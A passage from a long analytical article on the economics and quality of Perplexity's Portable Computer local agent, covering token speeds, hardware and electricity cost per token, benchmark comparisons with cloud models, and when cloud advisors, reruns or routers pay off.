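An agent reads far more than it writes. Unlike writing speed, reading speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can calculate, because it can take in thousands of prompt tokens in one pass and loads the parameters once for all of them. On the Spark, LMSYS (2025), a research group that works on inference software, measured 803 tokens per second for reading and 2.7 for writing with Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model, at 8 bits.

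The computation per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, so a 27-billion-parameter model should read about 2,000 tokens per second on the same machine. In the twenty-step example at the start, a model that starts afresh at each step reads 480,000 tokens, which would take about four minutes at that speed. With caching, it reads only the 43,000 new tokens, which would take about 20 seconds.

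Writing is slower than reading. If the model writes 300 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, it writes 6,000 tokens over the task, which takes more than eight minutes at 12 tokens per second and five minutes at 20. Reading adds very little to the length of the task when the cache works, but lengthens it by almost half when the cache doesn't.

The cache works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. When Portable Computer's harness summarises earlier material, the machine must reprocess everything from the summary onwards. The same may happen when the harness drops a skill. Summarising and dropping skills are probably still worth the delay.

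The local agent used 520,000 tokens per task in Perplexity's benchmark. Almost all of them must have been input, because generating that many at the Spark's 12 tokens per second would have taken twelve hours per task.

A long context also slows writing, because the processor has to read the stored text for every new token. The size of the slowdown depends on the machine and the model. In a Tom's Hardware test that generated 4,096 tokens on each machine, a Strix Halo machine took twice as long as the Spark at the longest contexts. The review also found that the Spark is much faster at reading prompts, which matters more for an agent than for a chatbot.

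### Why a bigger model would be slower

The Spark has room for much larger models than the one Portable Computer uses, but they can be slow. Quijano reports that Perplexity told journalists at the briefing it had chosen the model's size for responsiveness as well as for memory. In *Performance report*, a forum post about Mistral's 128-billion-parameter Medium 3.5, a Spark owner reports generating about 2 tokens per second, or 7 to 9 with a draft model. The machine processed prompts at about 190 tokens per second, so the 43,000 tokens in the example would take nearly four minutes to process even with a perfect cache.

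Speed depends on the number of active parameters. *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* describes a model that is almost as large as Mistral's but uses only 12 billion parameters at a time. The tester recorded 23.45 tokens per second with multi-token prediction, over 104 tests lasting nearly six hours, and the speed stayed steady up to a context of 100,000 tokens.

| Model on the Spark or another GB10 machine | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second |
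|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, 4 bits | 35 billion | 3 billion | 63.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 4 bits, no guessing | 26 billion | 4 billion | 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 4 bits, with guessing | 120 billion | 12 billion | 23.45 |
| Dense model, conditions not given (HotHardware) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8 bits | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, no guessing | 128 billion | 128 billion | about 2 |

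A 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would therefore fit on the Spark and could generate text about as fast as Portable Computer's current model does with speculative decoding. Perplexity hasn't announced this option, and the model would be far too large for the 24 GB cards that Perplexity also wants to support. For now, the spare memory is useful for long contexts and other programs.

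The memory also lets the machine answer several requests at once. Each time the processor reads the parameters, it can write one token for every request in the batch, so total output rises, though each request may slow down a little. An office sharing one Spark could get several times as many tokens from it as a single user. A single user might also benefit if Portable Computer ran its subagents in parallel, but the published descriptions do not cover whether it does so locally.

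### Hardware cost per million tokens

The hardware cost of each token is the price of the machine divided by the number of tokens it writes before its owner replaces it. Three years contain about 94.6 million seconds, so the cost per million tokens is

price ÷ (94.6 × tokens per second × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the time that the machine spends writing. At the old price of $4,699, a Spark in constant use would have cost $4.14 per million tokens at 12 tokens per second and $0.83 at 60. The table adds the newer prices and the speed of 20 that guessing might make possible.

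| Price | 12 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,699 (Spark, until October) | $4.14 | $2.48 | $0.83 |
| $4,999 (64 GB version) | $4.40 | $2.64 | $0.88 |
| $6,995 (Spark, since October) | $6.16 | $3.70 | $1.23 |
| $7,901 (Dell, late November) | $6.96 | $4.18 | $1.39 |

The choice of model affects the cost per token more than the price rise does. A buyer who pays $6,995 and runs a mixture-of-experts model at 60 tokens per second still gets cheaper tokens than one who paid $4,699 and runs the dense model. The lack of a Nemotron 3.5 Lightning option therefore matters to the economics of Portable Computer, provided the faster model can do the same work.

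Utilisation matters more than either. At 10%, or almost two and a half hours of generating text every day, all the figures in the table are ten times as high. A $6,995 Spark then costs $61.60 per million tokens at 12 tokens per second and $12.30 at 60.

Even 10% utilisation is a lot for one person. If each of the 32 tasks in the sample month required 10,000 output tokens, a hypothetical figure that includes any reasoning the model writes before it answers, the Spark would finish the month's work in about seven and a half hours at 12 tokens per second. That is a utilisation of 1%, at which the hardware would cost roughly $600 per million tokens. A faster model lowers the cost per token only if the user has enough work to fill the time saved. For this user, the machine would write the same number of tokens and sit idle for longer, so the cost per token would not fall.

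The formula also assumes that the machine is worth nothing after three years. If the owner could sell it for half its purchase price, all the figures would halve. The memory shortage has kept resale values up so far, but nobody can know whether the shortage will last until 2029.

Graphics cards cost much less per token than a Spark. If a used RTX 3090 costs $1,000 and generates 42 tokens per second, it would cost $0.25 per million tokens in constant use, about one twenty-fifth as much as a $6,995 Spark generating 12 tokens per second. An RTX 5090, at Nvidia's figure of 131 tokens per second, would cost $0.16 per million tokens at its launch price, or $0.56 if the card were priced the same as a Spark. These figures exclude the rest of the PC, which adds no cost if the owner already has one.

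### Electricity

Tom's Hardware rates the Spark's power supply at 240 watts, with up to 140 for the GB10 chip and the other 100 for the drive, network and ports. These are upper limits rather than measurements. The reviewers did log the energy that the Spark and the Strix Halo machine used while generating text, but only to compare the two. Both used about the same energy per token with an empty context, while at the longest contexts the Spark used half as much as the Strix Halo machine.

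Electricity costs less than the hardware, even at the full 240 watts. Writing a million tokens at 12 tokens per second takes 23 hours and uses at most 5.6 kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.11 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 140 watts, the cost falls to $0.65. A mixture-of-experts model running at 60 tokens per second would use a fifth as much electricity. Running constantly, a $6,995 Spark would use at most $420 of electricity a year. The hardware and electricity together would then cost at most $7.27 per million tokens with the slow model and $1.45 with the fast one.

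At low utilisation, idle power also adds to the cost. If a Spark drew a hypothetical 40 watts when idle and its owner never switched it off, idle power would add about $1.70 per million tokens at 10% utilisation and the slow speed. That is more than the cost of the electricity used to generate the tokens, but much less than the $61.60 for the hardware. An owner who doesn't need the agent to work overnight can avoid most of the idle cost by turning the machine off.

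Graphics cards draw more power but finish sooner. An RTX 3090 running at its full 350 watts, in a PC that uses another 100, would need about 3 kilowatt-hours for a million tokens, or $0.60. For someone who already owns the card for gaming, that electricity is the only additional cost of local output apart from the Perplexity subscription.

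## Judging which tasks the local model can finish

On a standard test of command-line work, the model in Portable Computer finishes about 60% of tasks, while the best cloud models finish nearly 90%. The gap is much smaller on short office jobs such as summarising an article, and may disappear. Whether local work saves or loses money therefore depends mostly on how often the user has to correct or repeat it.

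### How Perplexity fitted the harness to a small model

General-purpose harnesses are built for frontier models that can follow a very long text, choose among many tools and plan far ahead. Small models do all three poorly, according to research Nuñez reported at the launch. Perplexity uses short instructions, a small set of core tools, on-demand skills and command-line connectors, so the model has less to read and fewer options to choose from.

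If five ordinary connectors each offered 20 actions, and each action needed a 150-token description, the descriptions would take up 15,000 tokens at every step, even when the task needed none of them. That is 15% of the 100,000 tokens that the model can handle well. In the earlier example, where a task starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, loading these connectors would make the text pass 100,000 tokens at the 42nd step instead of the 49th.

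The harness then has to summarise, which always loses some information. A task that finishes within 40 steps avoids this loss, which is one reason to give the local model short jobs.

Perplexity also added self-checks. Nuñez describes hooks (small routines that run at set points) that monitor the health of a task, and SiliconANGLE mentions a mechanism that verifies answers. Neither report explains what the checks look for or how many errors they catch. Running a script to see whether it works is a stronger check than asking a 27-billion-parameter model to reread its own answer, because rereading probably won't supply a fact the model lacks.

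The other adaptation is PPLX 27B. According to Build Fast with AI's *Perplexity Portable Computer Review* (2026), Perplexity trained it on synthetic tasks modelled on how people use Computer, without real user data. The review describes no tests of its own, and its rating of 8.3 out of 10 is based on Perplexity's figures.

### Perplexity's tests against other harnesses

To find out whether the harness helps, Perplexity ran Qwen 3.8 27B in its own harness and in two open-source ones, Pi and Hermes. Its main test was the Local Knowledge Work Bench, an internal set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. It also used BrowseComp, a public set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and ParseBench-100, which tests the understanding of visual documents. TechSpot reported these scores:

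| Test | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

The press accounts of the 53-task benchmark do not explain how Perplexity scored it, but the scores can't be plain counts of tasks passed. Passing 43 tasks would give 81.1% and passing 44 would give 83.0%, so no whole number of tasks gives 82.6%, and the other scores don't match whole numbers either. Perplexity must have given partial credit or averaged several runs, so a score of 82.6% doesn't mean that 82.6% of the results were ready to use.

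Fifty-three tasks are also too few to separate harnesses that perform similarly. If each task were a simple pass or fail, the standard error would be

√(0.826 × 0.174 ÷ 53) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of roughly 72% to 93%. Partial credit would probably narrow that somewhat. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks also helps, because a hard task is hard for all of them. But the lead over Pi is worth fewer than three tasks. If the two harnesses had differed on nine tasks and Perplexity's had won six of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The lead over Hermes, between four and five tasks, is a little more persuasive.

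PPLX 27B scored 85.4% on the same benchmark, 2.8 points more than the original model, but that gain is well within the margin of error. It also used 30% more tokens (678,000 instead of 520,000). Perplexity built both the training tasks and the benchmark around its own product, so the gain may be smaller on other people's work.

The evidence from web research is much stronger. Build Fast with AI puts the number of BrowseComp questions at 1,266, so the margin of error is under three points, and Portable Computer leads Pi by more than 16. It also took 51% less time than Pi and used 70% fewer tokens. Compared with Hermes, tbreak reports 61% less time and 16% fewer tokens on web research. Those time savings matter on a slow machine. Still, one answer in three was wrong, on questions chosen for their difficulty.

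None of the coverage gives a cloud model's score on the 53 tasks, so the benchmark can't show how much quality a user gives up by working locally. Perplexity said it planned to release the benchmark, which would let others run that comparison. The company's closest answer concerns a related Mac product that splits work between local and cloud models. In Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, Perplexity's Jon Staff said a "fully frontier output is going to almost always be better", but added that some users don't need the best models.

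### The gap on command-line tasks

Perplexity compared local and cloud models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The tasks range from system administration to training a small model, and each counts only if the result passes every automated test. The local model scored 59.6%, or 53 of the 89 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored 82.4%. That 23-point gap is too large to attribute to the small number of tasks. With occasional advice from Opus 5, the local model reached 73%.

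Independent results agree closely. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ran dozens of models in the same simple harness, Terminus 2. The costs below are what the model provider would charge for an average task, not Perplexity credits.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.64% | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.27% | $1.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.64% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.03% | $0.05 |
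| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 76.40% | $0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 58.43% | $0.68 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.86% | $0.01 |

Two of these rows matter more to a buyer than the leaders do. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap cloud model, beat Qwen 3.8 27B by 20 points, so the alternative to local work need not be an expensive frontier model. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the faster local option that Perplexity has promised, failed nine tasks in ten, which makes it a poor value however cheap its tokens are. Further training in Perplexity's harness might help, but it would have to improve the model enormously.

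Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, reports a much higher score of 73.0% on the same benchmark. Run-to-run variation can't explain the difference, since Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists margins of about two to three points for leading models. More likely, Qwen tested under more generous conditions. Its table gives Claude Opus 4.6 78.2%, whereas Vals AI measured only 71.91% for the newer Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2. Vals AI enforces a time limit, and Qwen 3.8 27B took almost 15 minutes per task, more than twice as long as Opus 5.5. If the time limit lowered its score, a user at home who is willing to wait might see the model finish more than 58% of such tasks.

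Harder tasks would probably widen the gap. Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out because leading models had nearly exhausted the older tasks. On the new ones, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 14.3% and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, although Vals AI had found them only seven points apart on version 2.1. GLM 5.2, a very large open-weight model that beat Qwen 3.8 27B on the older test, scored 5.1%. Cloud models have since improved again. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts the leaders at 64% to 67% on another set of hard tasks.

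### Newer local models

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna on a broad index of intelligence tests. The two models did not tie on command-line work, as the Vals AI table shows.

Artificial Analysis later replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* page now lists the model's score as 20 at the highest reasoning effort, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning switched off. The model hasn't changed, so the drop from 52 to 20 comes from the new tests. At the highest effort, a task took 28.8 minutes on a cloud server generating 64 tokens per second. The same output would take about two and a half hours on a Spark generating 12 tokens per second.

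On 4 December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which looks better suited to the Spark. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, so it should be about as fast as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives the model's score on the new index as 25, five points above Qwen 3.8 27B. Qwen4 also beat the older model on 10 of 12 published tests. HotHardware wrote at Portable Computer's launch that mixture-of-experts models are generally somewhat less capable than dense ones, but a newer generation can evidently make up the difference.

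Perplexity has not announced support for Qwen4-35B-A3B, but the promised option to bring your own model would be the obvious way to try it. Without Perplexity's further training, it may perform worse in the harness than its index score suggests. Still, local quality could improve over the three years the machine might last, though the cloud models will improve too.

### Routine office work

The best evidence for the quality of local work comes from a small test by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who gave 25 tasks from a real work queue to Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. The tasks included researching startups and summarising articles. A third model scored the unlabelled answers, and Qwen and DeepSeek both averaged 8.0 out of 9. Tunguz also had the third model score identical answers twice, and the two scores differed by 0.16 on average, so inconsistent scoring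 is unlikely to have hidden a large difference between the models.

The test is a limited guide to agent work because DeepSeek V4 Flash is a cheap model rather than a frontier one, and the average answer took fewer than 400 tokens, about the length of an email. Long tasks give a model many more chances to make mistakes. In June, Tunguz had compared an older local Qwen model with Claude Opus 4.5 on routine tasks. Both completed them correctly, but Opus's answers were better structured and Qwen's were shorter. The United Nations University similarly concluded that local models were good enough for routine queries after building a system that answers questions from its own documents.

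Extracting data from documents also looks promising. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model scored 94.68 on short documents and 87.54 on medium ones in an independent extraction test by the software company LlamaIndex. Qubrid sells access to the model but did not run the test. Even high scores can leave a lot of checking. If 94.68% of individual fields are correct and errors are independent, an invoice with ten fields is entirely correct only 58% of the time (0.9468 to the tenth power). Real errors tend to cluster in badly scanned documents, so the true share of error-free invoices is probably higher.

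Qwen's results on longer office work are mixed. The model scored 70.7 on the company's in-house office benchmark, slightly above Opus 4.6, but only 33.4 on JobBench, a set of professional job tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it scored 30.8, compared with 40.0 for Opus 4.6. A smaller model can store fewer facts, so it will do better when working from a file than when answering from memory.

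Taken together, the results suggest the following starting points.

| Job | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise, sort or label short texts | Local | Equal quality in a small blind test |
| Extract fields from invoices or forms | Local, with totals checked | High scores on short documents |
| Find facts on the web | Local, if each answer has a source to check | Two-thirds correct on hard questions |
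| Review a folder or draft a report | Local as a trial | 82.6% on Perplexity's benchmark, with no cloud comparison |
| Write a small script with a clear test | Local as a trial | About 60% on command-line tasks, but failures are easy to see |
| Change a large program | Cloud | A wide gap that probably grows with difficulty |
| Answer specialist questions without source documents | Cloud | Weaker factual knowledge |

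Even Nvidia, which profits from local work, makes a similar distinction, recommending local models for "everyday tasks" and cloud models for complex work.

Some jobs move up or down the table depending on how easily the user can check them. Renaming 300 files from a list is tedious, but the user can see at a glance whether it worked. A tax summary may be easier for the model and still be a poor choice, because the user would have to go through the whole folder again to find one missing form.

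### How failure shows

A model that has lost context can no longer use some information from earlier in the task. It may request a file it has already read, apply a rule to only the first ten documents, or omit from the final table a fee it found at the start. These errors are more likely after the harness has summarised the task, because the agent must reopen the source to recover any detail the summary left out. Splitting a folder into batches and saving the findings from each batch to a file prevents most of these errors.

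Loops are easier to spot. The agent repeats a failed command with trivial changes, or the model keeps writing the same passage. Qwen's documentation describes a setting to reduce "endless repetition". According to the documentation, lower reasoning effort can also lead to repeated retries, which make the whole task slower. In the cloud, a loop soon shows in the credit counter, as the $200 repair attempt at Builder.io did. On a local machine the counter stays at zero, so a user who leaves the agent running overnight may not notice a loop until morning. A time limit for each task is a reasonable substitute for a spending limit.

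Plausible but wrong output does the most harm, because nothing looks broken. A report may cite a real document for a number that isn't in it, or add up a column correctly after missing two of its rows. Self-checks that confirm a file exists or a script runs won't catch such errors. The user has to compare the result with the source, starting with the figures that would change a decision.

### Testing your own tasks

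Published benchmarks can't settle how well the model will handle a particular person's files. A test with about 25 real tasks takes a few days of part-time work:

1. Choose tasks from the past month or two in roughly their normal proportions. Include several with known answers and a few that went badly in the cloud.
2. Before running anything, write down what a usable result must contain, such as "every fee above $50, with the page number".
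3. Run each task locally in a new thread. Refuse any request to use a cloud model, and count the task as a failure if the agent can't finish without it.
4. Run the same instructions in the cloud, or reuse an earlier cloud result if the files and instructions haven't changed.
5. Ask someone to remove the labels and shuffle the results. Judge each pair against the written requirements, and record how many minutes you spend checking and repairing each result.
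6. Repeat five of the local tasks to see how much the results vary.

Totals from so few tasks give only a rough estimate of the local model's success rate. If 20 of 25 results are usable, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Even ten successes out of ten on one kind of job are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, which may be fine for sorting articles but would be alarming for payroll.

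Someone who doesn't own the hardware can do most of this before buying it. Cloud providers rent out Qwen 3.8 27B, and either Pi or Hermes can supply a harness. At the $0.68 per task that Vals AI recorded, 25 tasks would cost about $17, far less than the price of a Spark. The trial would leave out Perplexity's harness and PPLX 27B, which may make Portable Computer look worse than it is. The rented model may also run at higher precision than the compressed local version, which could make the results look too good. Since the files go to a cloud provider, the trial should use documents that aren't confidential.

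### Counting the user's time

Cloud results need checking too, so only the extra time counts against the local model. Moving a task to the local machine is worthwhile, before counting the cost of the machine, if

credits saved > v × (c + f × r),

where v is the value of a minute of the user's time, c is the extra time spent checking each result, f is the increase in the failure rate and r is the time lost to each failure.

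Suppose a user's time is worth $40 an hour, or 67 cents a minute. Suppose also that each local report takes two extra minutes to check, and that working locally raises the failure rate from 10% to 25%, with each failure taking 20 minutes to find and fix. Local work then takes an average of 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5 extra minutes per task, worth $3.33. At Zieminski's measured cost of $1 to $3 for a complex task, the user would be better off paying for credits. At Perplexity's published range of $3.50 to $9.50, local work would still cost less, though by only 17 cents at the lower end. For a simple task that uses 50 credits, 45 seconds of extra attention cancels the saving.

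The $80 cloud bill for the sample month of 32 tasks equals two hours of this user's time, or less than four minutes per task. If the user has to repeat a quarter of the work in the cloud, the saving falls by about $20, to the equivalent of 90 minutes for the month. The time the machine spends working doesn't count if the user is doing something else, but a failed overnight job may delay the work by a day.

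## Deciding when to pay for a cloud model

When the local model gets stuck, Portable Computer offers to send the difficult step to a stronger model in the cloud. In a test by Perplexity, occasional help from Claude Opus 5 eliminated a third of the local model's failures. But the help was expensive for what it achieved, and a user would have done slightly better keeping each task entirely local or giving all of it to Opus. Of those two options, Opus is better once a failure costs more than about $2.85, or a little over four minutes for a user whose time is worth $40 an hour.

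### From a stuck step to a cloud answer

The agent decides when to ask for a cloud model's help, so users don't have to write rules about which work to send, Tom's Guide explains. If the user agrees, the step goes to one of more than 15 frontier models, according to Nvidia. This uses credits, and the agent then continues the task locally with the answer.

For example, the local model might list every fee in the folder of investment documents without help, but be unable to work out whether selling a particular fund would trigger a tax bill. It could then send that question and the relevant figures to a cloud model, and use the answer to finish its report.

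All this depends on the local model detecting when it needs help. A command that fails three times is an obvious sign of trouble, but if the model produces a plausible wrong answer, the agent will probably finish the task without requesting help.

Perplexity's published credit ranges cover whole tasks, so the price of a single step is hard to predict. It probably rises with the amount of task history sent with that step, so a step late in a long task could cost several times as much as an early one.

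The Mac version, which arrived in October, suggests that web work may also need the cloud. *Perplexity Computer’s Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that this version uses cloud models, with the user's permission, for jobs such as browsing the web and using online apps. If Portable Computer works the same way, a research task could lead to permission requests and credit charges even when the local model isn't stuck.

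### How an advisor works

A cloud model can also act as an advisor. The local model keeps the task, gets guidance from the stronger cloud model, and then does the step itself. Perplexity tested this arrangement with Opus 5 as the advisor. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells a similar one to developers and explains how it works.

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the stronger model reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's reasoning. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests consulting the advisor before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back, and before declaring the task complete. The final check is especially useful with a small model because it can catch mistakes the model missed.

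Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* argues that this costs much less than using the stronger model throughout, because the advisor writes so little. But the advisor may have to read a lot. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a consultation at the twentieth step of the earlier example would cost about 22 cents for reading the 43,000-token history and 4 cents for writing the advice. Two such consultations would cost about 50 cents. A model that runs the whole task can reread most of the history from its cache at a discount, but an advisor called only occasionally may lose that discount because its cache has expired.

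An advisor can still lower the bill when the main model also charges by the token, probably because good advice prevents wasted steps. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Claude Sonnet with Opus as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a programming benchmark, and cost 11.9% less per task. It also describes a test in which a specially trained advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 on software tasks, with no change in how many it solved.

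Those saved steps would cost no credits on a user's own machine. The owner of a Spark would get the result sooner, but would pay for the advice without saving any credits.

### What the advisor test implies

In Perplexity's comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the local model scored 59.6% alone. With Opus 5 as advisor, it scored 73.0% at an estimated $0.415 per task. Opus 5 running throughout scored 82.4% at an estimated $0.65 per task. These estimates cover the cost of running the models, and the credits Perplexity would charge a subscriber may differ.

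Dividing cost by success rate overstates the advisor's value, because it credits the advisor with tasks the local model would have solved alone. By this measure, each solved task costs about $0.57 with the advisor ($0.415 ÷ 0.730) and $0.79 with Opus throughout ($0.65 ÷ 0.824). But the local model would have solved 59.6% of the tasks without the advisor, at no cost beyond the machine and its electricity.

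The cost of each extra solved task is a better guide. Adding the advisor solves 13.4 more tasks in every hundred for $41.50, or about $3.10 each. Going from the advisor to Opus throughout solves another 9.4 for $23.50, or $2.50 each. Someone willing to pay $3.10 for an extra solved task should therefore be willing to pay $2.50 for the next one, and so use Opus throughout.

The table adds the cost of failures to the cost of the models. The last column uses the earlier example of a failure that takes 20 minutes to find and fix, at $40 an hour.

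| Arrangement | Solved | Model cost per task | Total if a failure costs $1 | Total if it costs $5 | Total if it costs $13.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 59.6% | $0 | $0.40 | $2.02 | $5.39 |
| Opus 5 as advisor | 73.0% | $0.415 | $0.69 | $1.77 | $4.01 |
| Opus 5 throughout | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.83 | $1.53 | $3.00 |

Local work is cheapest when a failure costs less than $2.85, and using Opus throughout is cheapest when a failure costs more than that. The advisor is never the cheapest option. It comes closest when a failure costs exactly $2.85, but it is still 3 cents more expensive than either alternative.

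In this test, using the advisor worked about as well as choosing tasks for Opus at random, though asking for advice at the right moments should work better. If a user had sent a random 64% of the tasks to Opus and left the rest to the local model, the average cost would also have been $0.415, and the expected score would have been about 74%.

The advisor falls short by too little to rule it out. With one more solved task, it would have matched the alternatives at a failure cost of $2.85. With two more, it would have been the cheapest choice for failure costs between about $2.65 and $3.30. A better-timed or cheaper advisor could widen that range. On the present figures, though, the advisor doesn't save money and is a compromise for people who want most of a task to stay on their machine.

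### Rerunning only the failures

A cheaper policy is to try every task locally and pay for the cloud only when the result is bad. The local model fails 40.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so rerunning those with Opus would cost 0.404 × $0.65, or about $0.26 per task averaged over all tasks. That is less than two-thirds of the cost of the advisor and about 40% of the cost of using Opus for every task.

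Combining the two models would solve at least as many tasks as using Opus for every task. The success rate would be 82.4% if Opus can solve everything the local model can, and about 93% if the two models' failures were independent. The actual rate is probably closer to 82.4%, because tasks that one model fails tend to be hard for the other.

Hard tasks also tend to cost more. If Opus cost twice as much on the tasks that the local model failed as on the others, the average would rise from $0.26 to about $0.37 per task, still slightly less than the advisor costs.

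All of this assumes that someone notices each failure, but there are no automated tests to reveal mistakes in work on a folder of brokerage statements. If the user misses half the failures, the policy costs 13 cents per task and solves about 71% of tasks, using the lower estimate of how many failed tasks Opus can solve. To match the advisor's 73%, the user would have to catch about 59% of the failures, and the cloud reruns would cost 15 cents per task.

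Noticing mistakes takes time, and the policy saves only 39 cents per task compared with using Opus throughout, which is worth 35 seconds of the user's time at $40 an hour. The policy therefore suits work with a built-in check, such as a script with a test or a ledger that has to balance. For a long report that someone must read closely to find the mistakes, starting in the cloud is usually cheaper.

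A rerun should also begin from clean copies of the files. A failed attempt may have renamed half a folder or posted a message to Slack, and the second model would have to deal with the results.

### Cheaper cloud models

Opus 5 was an expensive model to compare with. In separate runs of the same benchmark, Vals AI found that several models scored higher and cost less than Perplexity's advisor arrangement.

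| Model, running throughout | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.15% | $0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.90% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.03% | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.53% | $0.10 |

The two sets of costs aren't strictly comparable, because Vals AI used a different harness. It recorded $0.89 per task for Opus 5, whereas Perplexity estimated $0.65. But that difference is far too small to explain why Luna cost about an eighth as much as the advisor arrangement.

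In Vals AI's runs, Luna solved about 21 more tasks in every hundred than Qwen 3.8 27B, at 5 cents per task. Compared with free local work, each extra success cost about 24 cents, which equals 22 seconds of the user's time at $40 an hour. For command-line work that is allowed to leave the machine, a cheap cloud model is very hard to beat on cost.

A Portable Computer user may not get this price, because Perplexity charges in credits and may not offer Luna for escalation. A developer could buy access to Luna directly and run it in a free harness. For everyone else, it is worth checking which cloud models the app offers before approving the best-known one.

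### Letting software choose the model

Large users of AI face the same problem when choosing between expensive and cheap cloud models, and some use a router, which is software that chooses a model for each task or step. Nvidia describes several ways its free, open-source router, NeMo Switchyard, can do this. Its classifier uses a language model to pick a suitable model for a task, then keeps that choice. Its stage router chooses based on the agent's recent activity, using the stronger model after repeated errors and allowing the cheaper one when editing is steady and tests pass.

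Its escalation router is the most similar to Portable Computer. It starts each task on the cheap model, and a second model checks the agent's progress after every turn. LangChain, which makes agent software, tested a version that moves the task permanently to the expensive model after two bad assessments in a row. Portable Computer asks the user before moving a task and brings it back after the difficult step.

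Nvidia reports that in its internal benchmarks, Switchyard kept task completion at a frontier level for about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. LangChain's test had less favorable quality results. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) ran 145 tasks in customer support, incident investigation and office automation for *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as the cheap model.

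| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost of all 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Switchyard with both models | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

The router cut the cost by 74% and lost six points of accuracy. It beat the cheap model by only 2.3 points, less than the 2.7-point variation between individual runs. Here too, a random choice would have done almost as well. Sending a random 21% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron would have cost the same $3.00 and scored about 79.5%.

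Tangedipalli and Singh acknowledge that if cost came first, the cheap model alone would have been the better choice for this workload. They defend the router by arguing that nobody knows in advance which requests are hard. That is a fair argument, and a model's performance depends heavily on the workload. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning completed 77.7% of LangChain's tasks but only about 11% of the command-line tasks in Vals AI's runs, so a user who relied on either test alone could badly misjudge how the model would do on the other kind of work.

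Opus handled 7% of the calls but accounted for 68.4% of the spending, and the judge accounted for another 21.2%. Opus's share of calls ranged from 4.1% to 9.1% between runs, and the total cost ranged from $2.16 to $3.61. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* highlights this 67% swing in cost, which makes a router's bill hard to predict. Portable Computer's credit charges could vary similarly, since they also depend on how often a small model has difficulty.

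LangChain's researchers give a simple test of whether routing can pay for itself:

minimum share kept on the cheap model = judge's cost ÷ (expensive model's cost − cheap model's cost).

In Tangedipalli and Singh's runs, the required share was $0.64 ÷ $10.73, or about 6%, and the router kept 93%. If the two models cost nearly the same, the required share rises above 100% and routing can't save money. They point out that a cheap model on the user's own DGX Spark costs almost nothing per call, which makes routing worthwhile in more cases. This holds only once the user has paid for the Spark.

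Routing can make more sense for difficult programming. The software company Cognition applied Switchyard's stage method to Opus 5 and the cheaper Kimi K2.7. Nvidia reports that the pair scored 50.6% on Cognition's own coding benchmark at $3.11 per task, 2.8 points below Opus 5 alone and about 28% cheaper. Opus 5 alone must therefore have cost about $4.30 per task, which works out to roughly $43 in extra spending for each additional task it solved. The router would save money for a team that loses less than $43 on each failed task. In Perplexity's test, that threshold was only $2.50.

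### Planning in the cloud and working locally

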